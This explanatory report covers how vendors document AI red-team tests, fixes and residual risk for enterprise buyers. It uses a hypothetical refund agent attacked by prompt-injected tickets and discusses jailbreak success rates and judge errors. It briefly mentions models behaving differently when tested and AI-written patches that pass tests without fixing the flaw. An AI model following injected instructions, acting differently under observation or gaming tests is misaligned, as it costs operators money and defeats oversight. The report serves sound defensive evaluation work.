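# Red-team findings as evidence for enterprise buyers: documenting tests, fixes and residual risk

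## Why enterprise buyers ask for red-team evidence

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find ways to make it fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s. According to the paper, few people in AI without a military or security background knew of red teaming when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Companies that sell AI systems to other companies now commission such attacks on their own products and show customers a record of what the testers tried, what worked, what the vendor changed afterwards and what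 risk remains. Customers ask for this record because they want assurance, which in this field means both justified confidence in a claim about a system and the work of producing that confidence.

A hypothetical software company sells online shops a customer-support agent, which consists of a language model and the software that connects it to the shop's systems. The agent reads customer tickets and can issue refunds of up to $200. Anyone can file a ticket, so an attacker can file one containing text meant to make the agent pay a refund the shop does not owe. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its operator's wishes. The attack is possible because a language model receives both the operator's instructions and the customer's words as text, and does not reliably keep the two apart. One wrongful refund costs the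 shop at most $200, but filing a ticket takes almost no effort, and wording that works once may well work again.

### What the buyer cannot see

The vendor of the support agent has watched it fail in development, but the shop buying it has only seen a demonstration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of gap an information asymmetry, because developers know what safety problems arose while they built a system and how it did in internal tests, but don't disclose much of this. The report is describing the gap between policymakers and the companies that train large models. The shop is a step further away, since its vendor may not know everything the maker of the underlying model knows.

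The shop usually can't settle the matter by running its own attacks on the agent, either. Before signing, it rarely has more than a trial account, the terms of service may forbid attacks, and few retailers employ anyone who could carry them out. Waiting to test until after signing is a poor substitute because, as Sweeney (2026) writes in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, "a contract only compensates you after the damage is done." Sweeney is mostly discussing unmet promises and lock-in, but the point applies equally to security.

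Economists call trade under these conditions a "market for lemons", after the used-car buyer who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small version of such a market for AI. Over ten rounds, participants decided whether to hand a task to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants saw nothing about the systems' quality, while others saw an accuracy score, which could hide weak data. The accuracy score alone helped people avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling of their number, though the benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the pool. Even participants who saw scores for both accuracy and data quality handed over only about 58% of the decisions, to systems that were right 90% of the time.

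The labels in that experiment were true because the researchers wrote them, but in a sale the vendor does. Economic theory predicts that sellers will disclose quality voluntarily if disclosure costs nothing and buyers can verify it, since buyers would then take silence as a sign of poor quality. Erlei and colleagues note that in practice sellers often choose what to reveal and hide the rest.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed "FactSheets", forms of 23 open questions that US state and local governments put to AI vendors. Twenty-one contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance. Another vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. In interviews, vendors described the form as a way to stand out from competitors. The forms are voluntary and many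 are public, so vendors may well send private customers more under a confidentiality agreement. The questions also concerned performance in general, not resistance to attack. Still, the agencies often relied on certificates of general security practice, such as SOC 2, because they had nothing comparable for the AI's behaviour.

### Who wants what from the record

Six parties have a stake in a red-team record, and their interests pull it in different directions.

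| Party | In the example | What it wants from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The company selling the support agent | A quicker sale, without giving attackers a manual or creating needless liability |
| Model supplier | The company whose language model the agent runs on | Privacy for its own test results, and a clear line between its faults and the vendor's |
| Tester | The red team, in-house or hired | A scope it can cover in the time available |
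| Auditor | The firm that examines the vendor's controls | Documents it can check against a written standard |
| Buyer | The online shop | Grounds for trusting the agent with refunds, and a file that shows it took care |
| Insurer | The company covering losses at the vendor or the shop | A basis for deciding whether to cover the risk and at what price |

The vendor usually pays for the test and then uses the result to sell, which puts the tester in an awkward position. Testers also vary in competence. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, many buyers of red-teaming services struggle to tell whether a provider can test how a real system behaves or only run a packaged set of prompts. If the vendor cannot tell, a customer who only reads the report has even less to go on.

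Buyers often send their demands as a questionnaire. According to the practitioner's blog tianpan.co (2026), the security review of an AI feature is roughly 30% larger than that of an ordinary online product, with new questions about training data, prompt logs, model versions and what the model refuses to do. There is little evidence about insurers. An unsigned web guide, stateofai.pages.dev's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, lists usage policies, tool inventories, risk assessments and oversight records as things insurers require before covering AI. A red-team record could feed into such a risk assessment, but this isn't evidence that insurers ask for the record itself.

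### Red teams, penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

Vendors may respond to a request for red-team evidence with a different kind of document, so buyers need to know which questions they can answer with each kind.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined set of computers or software within an agreed scope and time. The shop can learn from it whether a skilled intruder got in, for instance through a badly configured login on the refund service. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, the same for every system, so the shop can compare how many of the standard attacks different models resisted. An audit of controls examines the organisation, checking whether the vendor follows its own policies or an outside standard, such as a rule about who may change the agent's instructions. An auditor can confirm that a vendor has a red-teaming procedure without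 anyone attacking the system.

Red teamers start from an attacker's aim and look for ways to achieve it against the system being tested. Bengio and colleagues see this freedom to adapt as red teaming's main advantage over benchmarks. For example, a red team can read a shop's refund rules, which a standard benchmark doesn't cover, and look for gaps in them.

Despite these definitions, Majumdar and colleagues find no agreement on the scope, structure or criteria of AI red teaming, and they would widen the term to include asking whether a company should build the system at all. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point to a resulting gap in testing, drawing on a review of 69 papers about conventional cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but they left out scanning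 and exploiting ordinary software. An attacker will take whichever route is weakest, so a shop that receives only one sort of report may have a good account of the model but none of the login page, or the reverse.

### Where the older practice strains

Software vendors have long shared penetration-test reports with customers, often as a summary with a note that the serious flaws have been fixed. This works tolerably well because, as Sinha and colleagues observe, common software vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, and a small change to the code often removes them. The tester writes down the steps that exploit the flaw, an engineer changes a few lines, and the tester repeats the steps to confirm that they no longer work.

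Repeating an attack on a language model may not reproduce the result, because models commonly choose their words partly at random. The same support ticket can get a refusal one time and a refund the next. Testers therefore run each attack repeatedly and report an attack success rate, which is the number of successful trials divided by all trials. They also state who the attacker is assumed to be and what counts as success. A single failed attack after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked.

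A fix may also be partial. According to Sinha and colleagues, many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Their example is images altered to fool a classifier, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress on robustness. A vendor can often reduce an attack's success rate, but an attack that works one time in fifty is still useful to someone who can try fifty times. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating such a weakness as a class and each working attack as one instance of it. This distinction helps buyers read a vendor's report, where "fixed" may mean that one wording no longer works while the broader weakness remains.

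Bengio and colleagues chart the prompt injection success rates that AI developers reported for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, with attackers given ten attempts. The rates fell over the period but stayed relatively high. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures can't be used to judge a product on sale today. They show why a vendor's honest report on a fix will often give a lower success rate, even if the buyer hoped to see the issue marked "closed".

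Conventional security also has flaws that can't be fully fixed, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, so the industry patches particular exploits, makes attacks harder and layers defences. Sinha and colleagues also point out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if the right controls surround them. This point is more hopeful for the support agent, because ordinary code that rejects any refund above $200 works no matter how thoroughly a ticket has manipulated the model. But a report on such a system has to cover the surrounding controls as well as the model, and a customer used to a short list of fixed flaws may not know to look for those controls.

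If the vendor of the support agent rents the model, it can change the agent's instructions, filters and permissions but cannot repair a weakness in the model itself. The model's supplier may also replace the version that the red team attacked, and the supplier's own tests did not cover the refund tool, which it never saw. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built on it, so a shop that buys five AI products may find that all five have the same weakness.

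### What a red team can miss

Suppose the testers attack the support agent for two weeks and get no refund. Bengio and colleagues warn that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". They write that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when access or resources are limited. Results can also vary considerably with the team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model could use. Some researchers question whether red teaming gives reliable and reproducible results at all. Existing guidelines on how to conduct it address part of the problem.

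*AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports a finding by the security company Lasso that the software wrapped around a model can influence red-teaming performance as much as the model does. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that companies can adjust the exercise to their own view of what matters, so red teaming can turn into "security theater" invoked whenever the public worries about AI.

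Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. They add that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, though some mature safety-critical industries must give such assurances for their products.

If a tester's ticket gets the agent to issue a refund, the agent can lose money that way, regardless of the testing team's size or method. To interpret a failed attack, buyers need to know those details and everything else about the effort behind it.

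### Three claims a vendor may be making

A vendor that shares a red-team record may be claiming that it tested the system, that it fixes what testers find, or that the system is secure. These claims need very different evidence, but vendors and buyers can easily confuse them in sales conversations.

The claim that the tests took place is the easiest to support. A dated report from a named team, with a description of the configuration it attacked, provides most of the evidence needed. The claim about repairs concerns the vendor's conduct over time, so it needs records linking each finding to a change and then to a new test. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" without a loop of tracking issues, ranking them by risk, putting mitigations in place and verifying that the fixes cause no new problems.

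Microsoft, a large buyer, has asked its own suppliers for evidence of both testing and fixes. Version 10 of its data protection requirements, issued in October 2024 (Microsoft, 2024), required suppliers of AI systems to have red-teaming processes in place, address vulnerabilities before deployment, and document both. It set no minimum red-teaming effort or acceptable attack success rate, and it did not require proof that the system would withstand future attacks.

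Microsoft has since dropped the red-teaming requirement. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), a guide by a firm that assesses suppliers against these rules, lists it among the requirements that version 12 removed. The same revision extended independent assurance to both publishers and deployers of AI systems. Version 12 is now in force, and Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance Program* page states that new suppliers cannot start work until they have completed the compliance cycle. Schellman interprets the revision mainly as consolidation, so the removal is weak evidence that Microsoft has lost interest in red teaming. Still, it shows that large buyers can drop explicit demands for this evidence.

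The claim that the system is secure needs the most support from the red-team record. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), a technical report on red teaming for company boards, states that "A red-team finding does not establish compliance, safety, or legality," a caution buyers can apply to any vendor's summary. For the online shop, security means that the agent will resist malicious tickets nobody has written yet, from people more patient than the testers, on whatever version of the model is running that day. A report that twenty attacks failed in March is relevant, but the shop still needs to know which twenty, against which version, and how hard the testers tried.

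## What a test record must contain

The vendor of the support agent hires an outside firm to attack it. This is the vendor's first campaign, meaning one complete exercise by one team. The testers write 40 attack templates, each a ticket with blanks for details such as the order number, and file each template ten times. Of the 400 tickets, 24 get a refund the shop does not owe, an attack success rate of 6%. If the vendor tells the shop only that "attacks succeeded 6% of the time", the shop cannot tell whether that rate is good. The table gives the rest of the record, with invented details.

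| Field | Entry for the first campaign |
|---|---|
| System under test | Support agent, release 3.2: the supplier's model at a dated version, with the same randomness setting as in live use; instructions version 14; ticket filter on; refund tool with a $200 limit; a test copy of the order database |
| Threat model | A member of the public who can file any number of tickets, has no inside knowledge and wants a refund the shop does not owe |
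| Scope | Refunds that an attacker can get through the text of a ticket |
| Exclusions | Attachments, the login page, staff accounts, the refund service's own code, other customers' data |
| Testers and access | Two people from an outside firm, which the vendor paid; they could read the agent's instructions and logs |
| Dates and effort | 2–13 March 2026, 20 person-days: one week exploring, one week of counted runs |
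| Trial | One ticket in a fresh conversation, with the order database reset beforehand |
| Trials and successes | 40 templates, 10 runs each: 24 successes in 400 trials (6%). Five templates worked, in 9, 7, 4, 3 and 1 of their ten runs |
| Scoring rule | Success means that the test ledger shows a refund the shop's written policy forbids |
| Judge | A script lists every refund in the ledger; both testers check each one against the policy |
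| Findings and severity | Finding A, medium: the agent refunds orders after the return period (3 templates, 20 of 30 runs). Finding B, high: the agent refunds an order it has already refunded (2 templates, 4 of 20 runs) |
| Reproduction steps | For each finding, the ticket text, the state of the order beforehand, the settings and the outcome of all ten runs |
| Logs | Every ticket, reply, tool call and ledger entry, which the testing firm keeps for two years |

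### The system, the attacker and the scope

The record must identify the exact configuration the testers attacked, because the model's name is not enough. If the testers had switched the ticket filter off, the 6% figure would apply to a product that no shop runs. If the vendor has since rewritten the agent's instructions, the figure applies to an older product, and a buyer can notice this only if the record has version numbers. *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment*, which sets out how UMass Chan Medical School's AI Assurance Lab reports on the AI systems it assesses, limits every finding to the version and configuration that the lab evaluated. Test dates help if the supplier has updated the model without changing its name, because a reader can then at least ask which version was running that week.

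The threat model states who the attacker is, what access they have, how much effort they put in, and what they want. Without it, the shop can't tell whether 6% is the rate for an ordinary customer or for a former employee who knows the agent's instructions. The choice of attacker also limits what testers can find. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that must decide whether its red team should test the building's security or try to deceive the staff. Lockpicks may be essential for getting through a door, but employees may grow suspicious of a visitor who carries them. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the test can give the bank a false sense of security.

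A list of exclusions stops readers from mistaking untested parts for secure ones. The first campaign produced no finding about attachments because nobody tested them. Conventional red teams settle such limits beforehand in formal rules of engagement. In the review that Sinha and colleagues draw on, none of the 99 papers about AI red teams reported a pre-engagement stage. The OWASP AI Exchange, an online AI security guide run by the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, lists three strategies in *AI security testing*: conventional security testing, checks that the model still performs to specification, and tests of whether the model withstands attack. The vendor's record covers only the third, through attacks on the agent.

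### The testers and their effort

The record should name the testers and their employer so that a buyer can look into their competence and independence. It should also state that the vendor paid them. It also matters who could change the text afterwards. UMass Chan Medical School lets an applicant check a draft for factual errors about the system and the test conditions, but gives the applicant no control over the criteria or the conclusions. The buyer could ask whether the vendor and its testers worked under a similar rule.

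The attacker in the threat model knows nothing about the agent's instructions, but the testers could read them. A vendor may give testers this access because they have two weeks and a real attacker has months, but it makes the test harsher. A buyer who doesn't know about it could wrongly prefer a rival product with a 4% rate whose testers had no such access. OWASP's guide to red teaming generative AI (2025) notes that testing purely from the outside does not suit every product. For systems deep inside a company's processes, it suggests giving testers partial inside knowledge or letting them start as if an attacker had already got in.

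An afternoon of testing without a wrongful refund is much weaker evidence than 20 person-days without one. How the team spent its time also affects the measured success rate. These testers explored for a week and settled on 40 templates before they began counting. If they had kept only the five templates that worked, the same 24 successes would have come from 50 trials, a rate of 48%. The 6% rate therefore applies to this set of templates and does not predict what share of real malicious tickets will succeed.

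### Severity and reproduction

A test record needs a separate field for severity because a success rate doesn't measure harm. Finding A succeeded in 20 of 30 runs and finding B in only 4 of 20, yet the vendor rated B more severe. The vendor rates a finding low if no money leaves the shop, medium if the loss cannot exceed the value of one order, and high if an attacker can repeat the loss on the same order. Finding A, a late refund, is medium because it costs the shop one sale. Finding B is high because an agent that refunds an order twice may refund it a third time.

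Another vendor might reasonably give more weight to frequency and rate A higher. A reader who sees only "one high, one medium" can't tell how the vendor chose those labels. In its criteria for choosing red-team providers, OWASP warns against scoring systems with no explanation of how severity is calculated, according to Help Net Security. OWASP also treats human verification as a core expectation for high-severity findings.

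Reproduction steps let someone else repeat the attack. For a model with random outputs, the steps have to include the settings and how often the attack worked. An engineer who tries an attack once will probably see it fail if it worked in only one of ten runs, and may dismiss the finding as a mistake if the record omits that rate.

### Why each template runs ten times

If the testers had filed each template once, they would probably have missed that weakest template. If its true chance of success is 10%, a single try fails nine times out of ten, but an attacker who files it 20 times has about an 88% chance of getting at least one refund (1 − 0.9²⁰). An attack that works with probability *p* succeeds at least once in *K* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Since an attacker can keep filing tickets, the chance over many tries may matter more to the shop than the chance on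 one.

A trial is the unit that testers count, and a campaign's success rate depends on which unit they choose. In the same campaign, 24 of 400 tickets succeeded (6%), 5 of 40 templates worked at least once in ten runs (12.5%), and the campaign as a whole got money out of the shop (1 of 1). All three figures are correct, so a percentage without its unit is close to useless. The raw counts matter too, partly because ten runs of one template resemble each other and carry less information than ten different attacks.

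Testers also need a rule for counting runs that end in a technical error. If 40 of the 400 tickets had timed out and the testers had dropped them from the total, the rate would have risen from 6% to 6.7% (24 in 360) with no change in the agent.

### Who decides that an attack worked

In the first campaign, an attack succeeds if money moves in a test ledger, which leaves little room for dispute. Many tests instead use an automated judge, often another language model, that reads the reply and decides whether the attack worked. Such a judge could record a false success if the support agent claims to have issued a refund without calling the refund tool, or miss a real one if the agent pays the refund but sends a vague reply. OWASP's guide advises people to review automated results for both kinds of error, since tools vary widely in how well they judge outcomes.

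Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose the true attack success rate is 6%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. The reported rate will average 0.9 × 6% + 0.05 × 94%, or 10.1%, and almost half of the reported successes would be false. When most attacks fail, even a small false-alarm rate matters a lot because it applies to so many failures.

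A reader who knows the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) can correct the reported failure rate by subtracting FPR and dividing by TPR − FPR. Here that is (10.1% − 5%) / 0.85, or 6%. To estimate TPR and FPR, testers have people score a sample of the same conversations, including some the judge marked as failures. Readers can't make this correction if the record only names the judge or gives a single accuracy figure.

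### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, argue that people often compare attack success rates that do not measure the same thing, and then wrongly conclude that one system is safer than another or that a fix has worked.

The 6% figure describes 400 particular tickets, but a vendor who cites it is usually making a claim about tickets that nobody has filed yet. Used that way, 6% is an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, testers need a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions attackers work under, such as their resources and information.

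According to the paper, two rates can be meaningfully compared if they have conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own probability. In the paper's example of incoherence, 65% of patients in a medical trial survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better if the researchers counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three for the standard one. Neither more patients nor a confidence interval would fix the comparison.

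Chouldechova and colleagues find an unfair comparison in well-cited work on jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested their own jailbreak and a rival one on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For each harmful request, they generated one response with the rival method and 392 with their own, eight under each of 49 settings, and scored the most promising of the 392. An attack with a 1% chance of working will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap between 89% and 31% can't show which method is better.

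To find out how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2. They used the same 100 requests and drew 49 responses to each under each setting. About 20% of single responses succeeded under almost every setting, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

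Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating the original question. Chu and colleagues (2024) had compared 17 methods, allowing about 50 tries each, with a baseline of asking each question once, unaltered. The baseline succeeded on 31% of 160 questions against Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same unaltered questions 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and most had stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but much of the methods' apparent power may have come from the number of tries.

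Test questions can make a measurement invalid. Some of Chu and colleagues' supposedly harmful questions were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten questions about political activities, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The equivalent error for the support agent would be a template that asks for a refund the shop really owes.

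Measurements can also be invalid because a judge makes different errors on different systems. In one constructed example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one system, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures as successes, so the reported success rate averages 60%. On the other, those figures are 76% and 16%, and the reported rate averages 46%. The paper also cites results from Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

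The models in these experiments are old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current products, but the arithmetic of repeated tries and judge errors holds for any model. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only aims to show that a failure is possible, since one documented success is enough to show it.

### A vendor that says its rate has halved

Suppose the vendor announces six months later that its attack success rate has fallen from 6% to 3%. The fall could reflect a real improvement, but the vendor could also produce it without changing the agent. Testers might add 40 templates that the agent already resists, which turns 24 successes in 400 trials into 24 in 800. Or they might replace the ledger check with an automated judge that misses half the successes and raises no false alarms.

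The vendor could make its results look even better by switching units between reports. If the earlier report had used the share of templates that worked at least once (12.5%) and the later one the share of tickets (6%), the reported rate would have fallen by more than half, even though both figures came from the same 400 tickets.

The average success rate can fall even as more templates succeed. Suppose the second campaign runs the original 40 templates ten times each and records 12 successes, each from a different template. The rate per ticket has halved to 3%, but the share of templates that worked at least once has risen from 12.5% to 30%, so a persistent attacker may now have more ways in. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same pattern at high temperatures.

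To support the claim, both campaigns should have used the same templates, runs per template, settings, attacker access and scoring rule. If an automated judge did the scoring, the vendor also needs the judge's error rates before and after the fix, which may change how the agent words its refusals and therefore how often the judge misclassifies them. Even then, the claim covers only those 40 templates, and some of the drop may be due to chance.

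A buyer can check these points only if someone kept the logs. Chouldechova and colleagues write that studies often define their success rates ambiguously, and that this is often impossible to correct later without very detailed data. They ran new experiments because the logged data from earlier work was not enough. The documentation for Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS*, a commercial tool, describes a spreadsheet export with every attack iteration and a PDF that summarises the results for executives. An analyst could recompute a rate under a different rule from the spreadsheet, but probably not from the PDF.

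### What published guidance asks for

OWASP's 2025 guide lists reporting as one of eleven activities, which run from scoping to a retest with its own report. It broadly advises presenting the findings clearly, with recommended fixes and a route for escalating them. It is more specific about automated tools, warning that a model that passes most of a tool's tests may still fail others. A model that fails them isn't necessarily insecure, because the tests may have been designed for a different type of model.

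The criteria for choosing providers are closer to a list of fields for a test record. Help Net Security describes them as calling for reproducible results, logs that allow an exact replay of multi-step attacks, and, for systems that can act, measures such as the rate of unsafe tool calls. For the support agent, that rate could include attempts to refund more than $200. The $200 limit would block these attempts, so they would never appear as successes in the ledger, but they would show that a ticket had manipulated the model.

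OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, has separate phases for reporting and remediation and emphasises reproducible findings. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, the draft that OWASP opened for comment in the summer included among its reporting metrics attack success rate, false-positive rate, recall (the share of real cases that a test catches) and pass@k (usually the chance of at least one success in *k* tries). The problem in the jailbreak studies was confusion between the success rate per try and pass@k, which is much less likely when a vendor reports both.

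UMass Chan Medical School's list comes from outside the security field but includes many of the same items: scope and intended use, version, configuration, dates, methods, severity and limitations. It also requires a plain statement that the lab's 25 test scenarios do not represent every possible interaction. The list does not mention repeated runs or a judge's error rates, so a report could meet every requirement without giving readers enough information to interpret a success rate.

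OWASP's guide presents red teaming as part of mapping, measuring and managing risks under the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This places the test within a company's wider risk management but does not give the vendor a template for the test record.

An international specification may eventually provide a common format. ISO/IEC (2025) registered a project on AI red teaming, numbered 42119-7, on 15 April 2025, and its planned scope includes procedures for documenting and reporting findings. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists it as an approved work item, which is an early stage of drafting. The scope describes the document as guidance, so even the finished version may not give auditors firm requirements to check.

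A related ISO/IEC project, 42119-8, covers quality assessment of generative AI systems that take and produce text. It builds on the red-teaming specification and includes good practice for documentation. The general part of the series, 42119-2, published in November 2025, applies existing software-testing standards to AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). A vendor that says its red-team report follows "ISO 42119" should therefore specify which part.

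## Recording fixes and retests

In the first campaign, testers found that the agent refunds orders after the return period (finding A) and refunds orders it has already refunded (finding B). A buyer who reads that both are "fixed" needs to know what the vendor changed, who checked the change and how hard they tried to get around it.

### From report to sign-off

The testers saw their first double refund on 4 March and delivered their report on 13 March. Three days later, an engineer triaged finding B. She confirmed that it was real and that nobody had already reported it, then assessed its severity and traced it to the refund tool. The tool did not check whether an order already had a refund, which left that check to the model.

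Triage can be the slowest step. The AI company Anthropic spent six months using its own models to search open-source software for security flaws and found more than 29,000 candidates. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them.

The vendor then sets a deadline for finding B and names an owner, one person with the authority to change the part at fault. The vendor's rule allows 30 days from the report for high-severity findings, so this one is due on 12 April. Even if the fault were in the rented model, the vendor would need an owner on its own staff to press the supplier for a fix and limit the harm in the meantime.

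The lasting fix is to make the refund tool reject a second refund, but that tool connects to every shop's payment system, and the change can't ship before the summer. The owner chooses a quicker fix, an additional filter that the vendor ships in release 3.3 on 7 April. The filter is a small language model that reads each ticket and blocks those that look like manipulation. The record should give the release number, describe the change and name whoever approved it. Testers then attack the new release, and the vendor's head of security, who had no part in building the filter, reads their results and signs off on a closing state.

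### Closing states

"Closed" on its own tells a buyer only that the vendor has stopped working on a finding. Five states cover most of the reasons.

| State | Meaning | Who should assign it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The weakness can no longer cause the harm, and the record explains why | A tester or reviewer who did not build the fix |
| Reduced | The attack works less often or does less damage, but it still works | A tester or reviewer who did not build the fix |
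| Accepted | The vendor knows about the weakness and has decided to live with it | An executive who answers for the losses |
| Disputed | Vendor and tester disagree about whether the finding is real or how severe it is | Either side can raise the dispute, and a third person settles it |
| Superseded | Another entry now covers the finding, or the vendor has withdrawn the feature | Whoever keeps the record, with a link to the other entry |

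Engineers should not judge their own fixes, partly because they want to finish and partly because they will probably overlook the same things when checking a fix that they overlooked when building it. Testers should not accept a risk on the vendor's behalf, since they don't bear the loss.

Disputed findings are common enough to need their own status in the record. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic's programme. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he analysed 34 of them and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Both sides can also accept that a flaw exists but disagree about its severity. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while the software's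 maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's public ledger of these findings has separate fields for the ratings given by the model, an outside security firm and the maintainer. A vendor could likewise record its own rating and its testers' rating separately, so that a buyer can see when the vendor has lowered a finding's severity.

The ledger is also a useful model for keeping a trustworthy record. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes an entry, and it leaves corrections visible. When it found in November 2026 that many reported findings duplicated others, it marked them as duplicates and published lower totals. Before it reveals the details of a finding, it also publishes a hash, a short code computed from a document that changes if anyone edits the document. Readers can later use the hash to check that the details match what Anthropic originally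 recorded. A vendor that hashed its red-team report on the day it arrived could show an auditor that the report had not been changed since.

### How far each kind of fix reaches

The narrowest fix would be for the vendor to store the five templates that worked and reject any ticket that matches one. This would stop people who copy those templates, but not anyone who writes a new one.

A filter can catch malicious tickets nobody has seen before. But it is usually a model trained on known attacks and ordinary messages, so an attacker can look for wordings it misjudges. A stricter setting catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine tickets. The vendor should therefore record how many genuine tickets the filter rejects, because a filter that rejected every ticket would also block every attack in a retest.

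Retraining the model may also protect against new wordings of an attack, and it helps every product that uses the model. Only the model's supplier can retrain the support agent's model. Retraining can also change how the model behaves elsewhere, which makes earlier test results less reliable.

Changing the prompt takes less work. The vendor adds an instruction to the agent never to refund an order twice. This applies to every ticket in principle, but the model may follow the attacker's text instead.

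The broadest fix is to remove a permission, as the $200 limit already does. If the refund tool rejects any refund that would take the total above what the customer paid, no wording can produce finding B. Finding A is harder to fix, because shops make exceptions for faulty goods and code can't easily judge those exceptions. The vendor could require a member of staff to approve each late refund. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that people tire of approving requests, and that an attacker can try to deceive the person as well as the model.

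A reviewer can verify a permission by reading the code. For the refund tool, the reviewer checks that every refund passes through the rule, that neither the model nor a ticket can alter the rule, and that the code is short enough to understand completely. Narisetty and colleagues trace these three requirements to a 1972 US Air Force study. If the code meets them, a few tests are enough to confirm that the rule is switched on, and the reviewer can predict what will happen with future tickets.

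Nobody can check a trained behaviour this way, because it depends on billions of numbers that can't be read to confirm that the model will refuse a second refund. Testers can only file tickets and watch how the model responds, which shows how it handles those tickets and, less certainly, similar ones. The same is true of a filter that is itself a model, and of a line in the prompt. Even when a reviewer can confirm by inspection that the rule blocks a second refund, an attacker may still talk the agent into a first refund that the shop doesn't owe.

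### Four retests

The weakest retest replays the original attack with the same settings and at least as many runs. If the attack still works, the fix has failed, but even if it no longer works, the vendor may have blocked only that attack. Fixes to ordinary software can be too narrow in the same way. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) describes patches that two leading AI models wrote for six serious vulnerabilities. The patches often covered only some of the vulnerable code paths, or passed the tests without fixing the root cause.

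Replaying variants is somewhat stronger. Testers change the wording, the length and the order details, which catches a fix that only recognises the old text. But they still start from the old attack and don't consider how the fix works.

In regression testing, the vendor reruns the saved attacks and variants on every release. A one-off retest can't detect a later change that undoes a fix, such as the supplier replacing the model or someone shortening the agent's instructions. Because engineers see the same attacks each time, they may end up tuning the product to those attacks. Keeping some templates hidden from them reduces this risk.

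The strongest retest is a new campaign by people who know the fix and are free to design attacks to get around it. It is also the most expensive, so vendors have a reason to just replay the original attacks.

### Defences that looked strong under fixed tests

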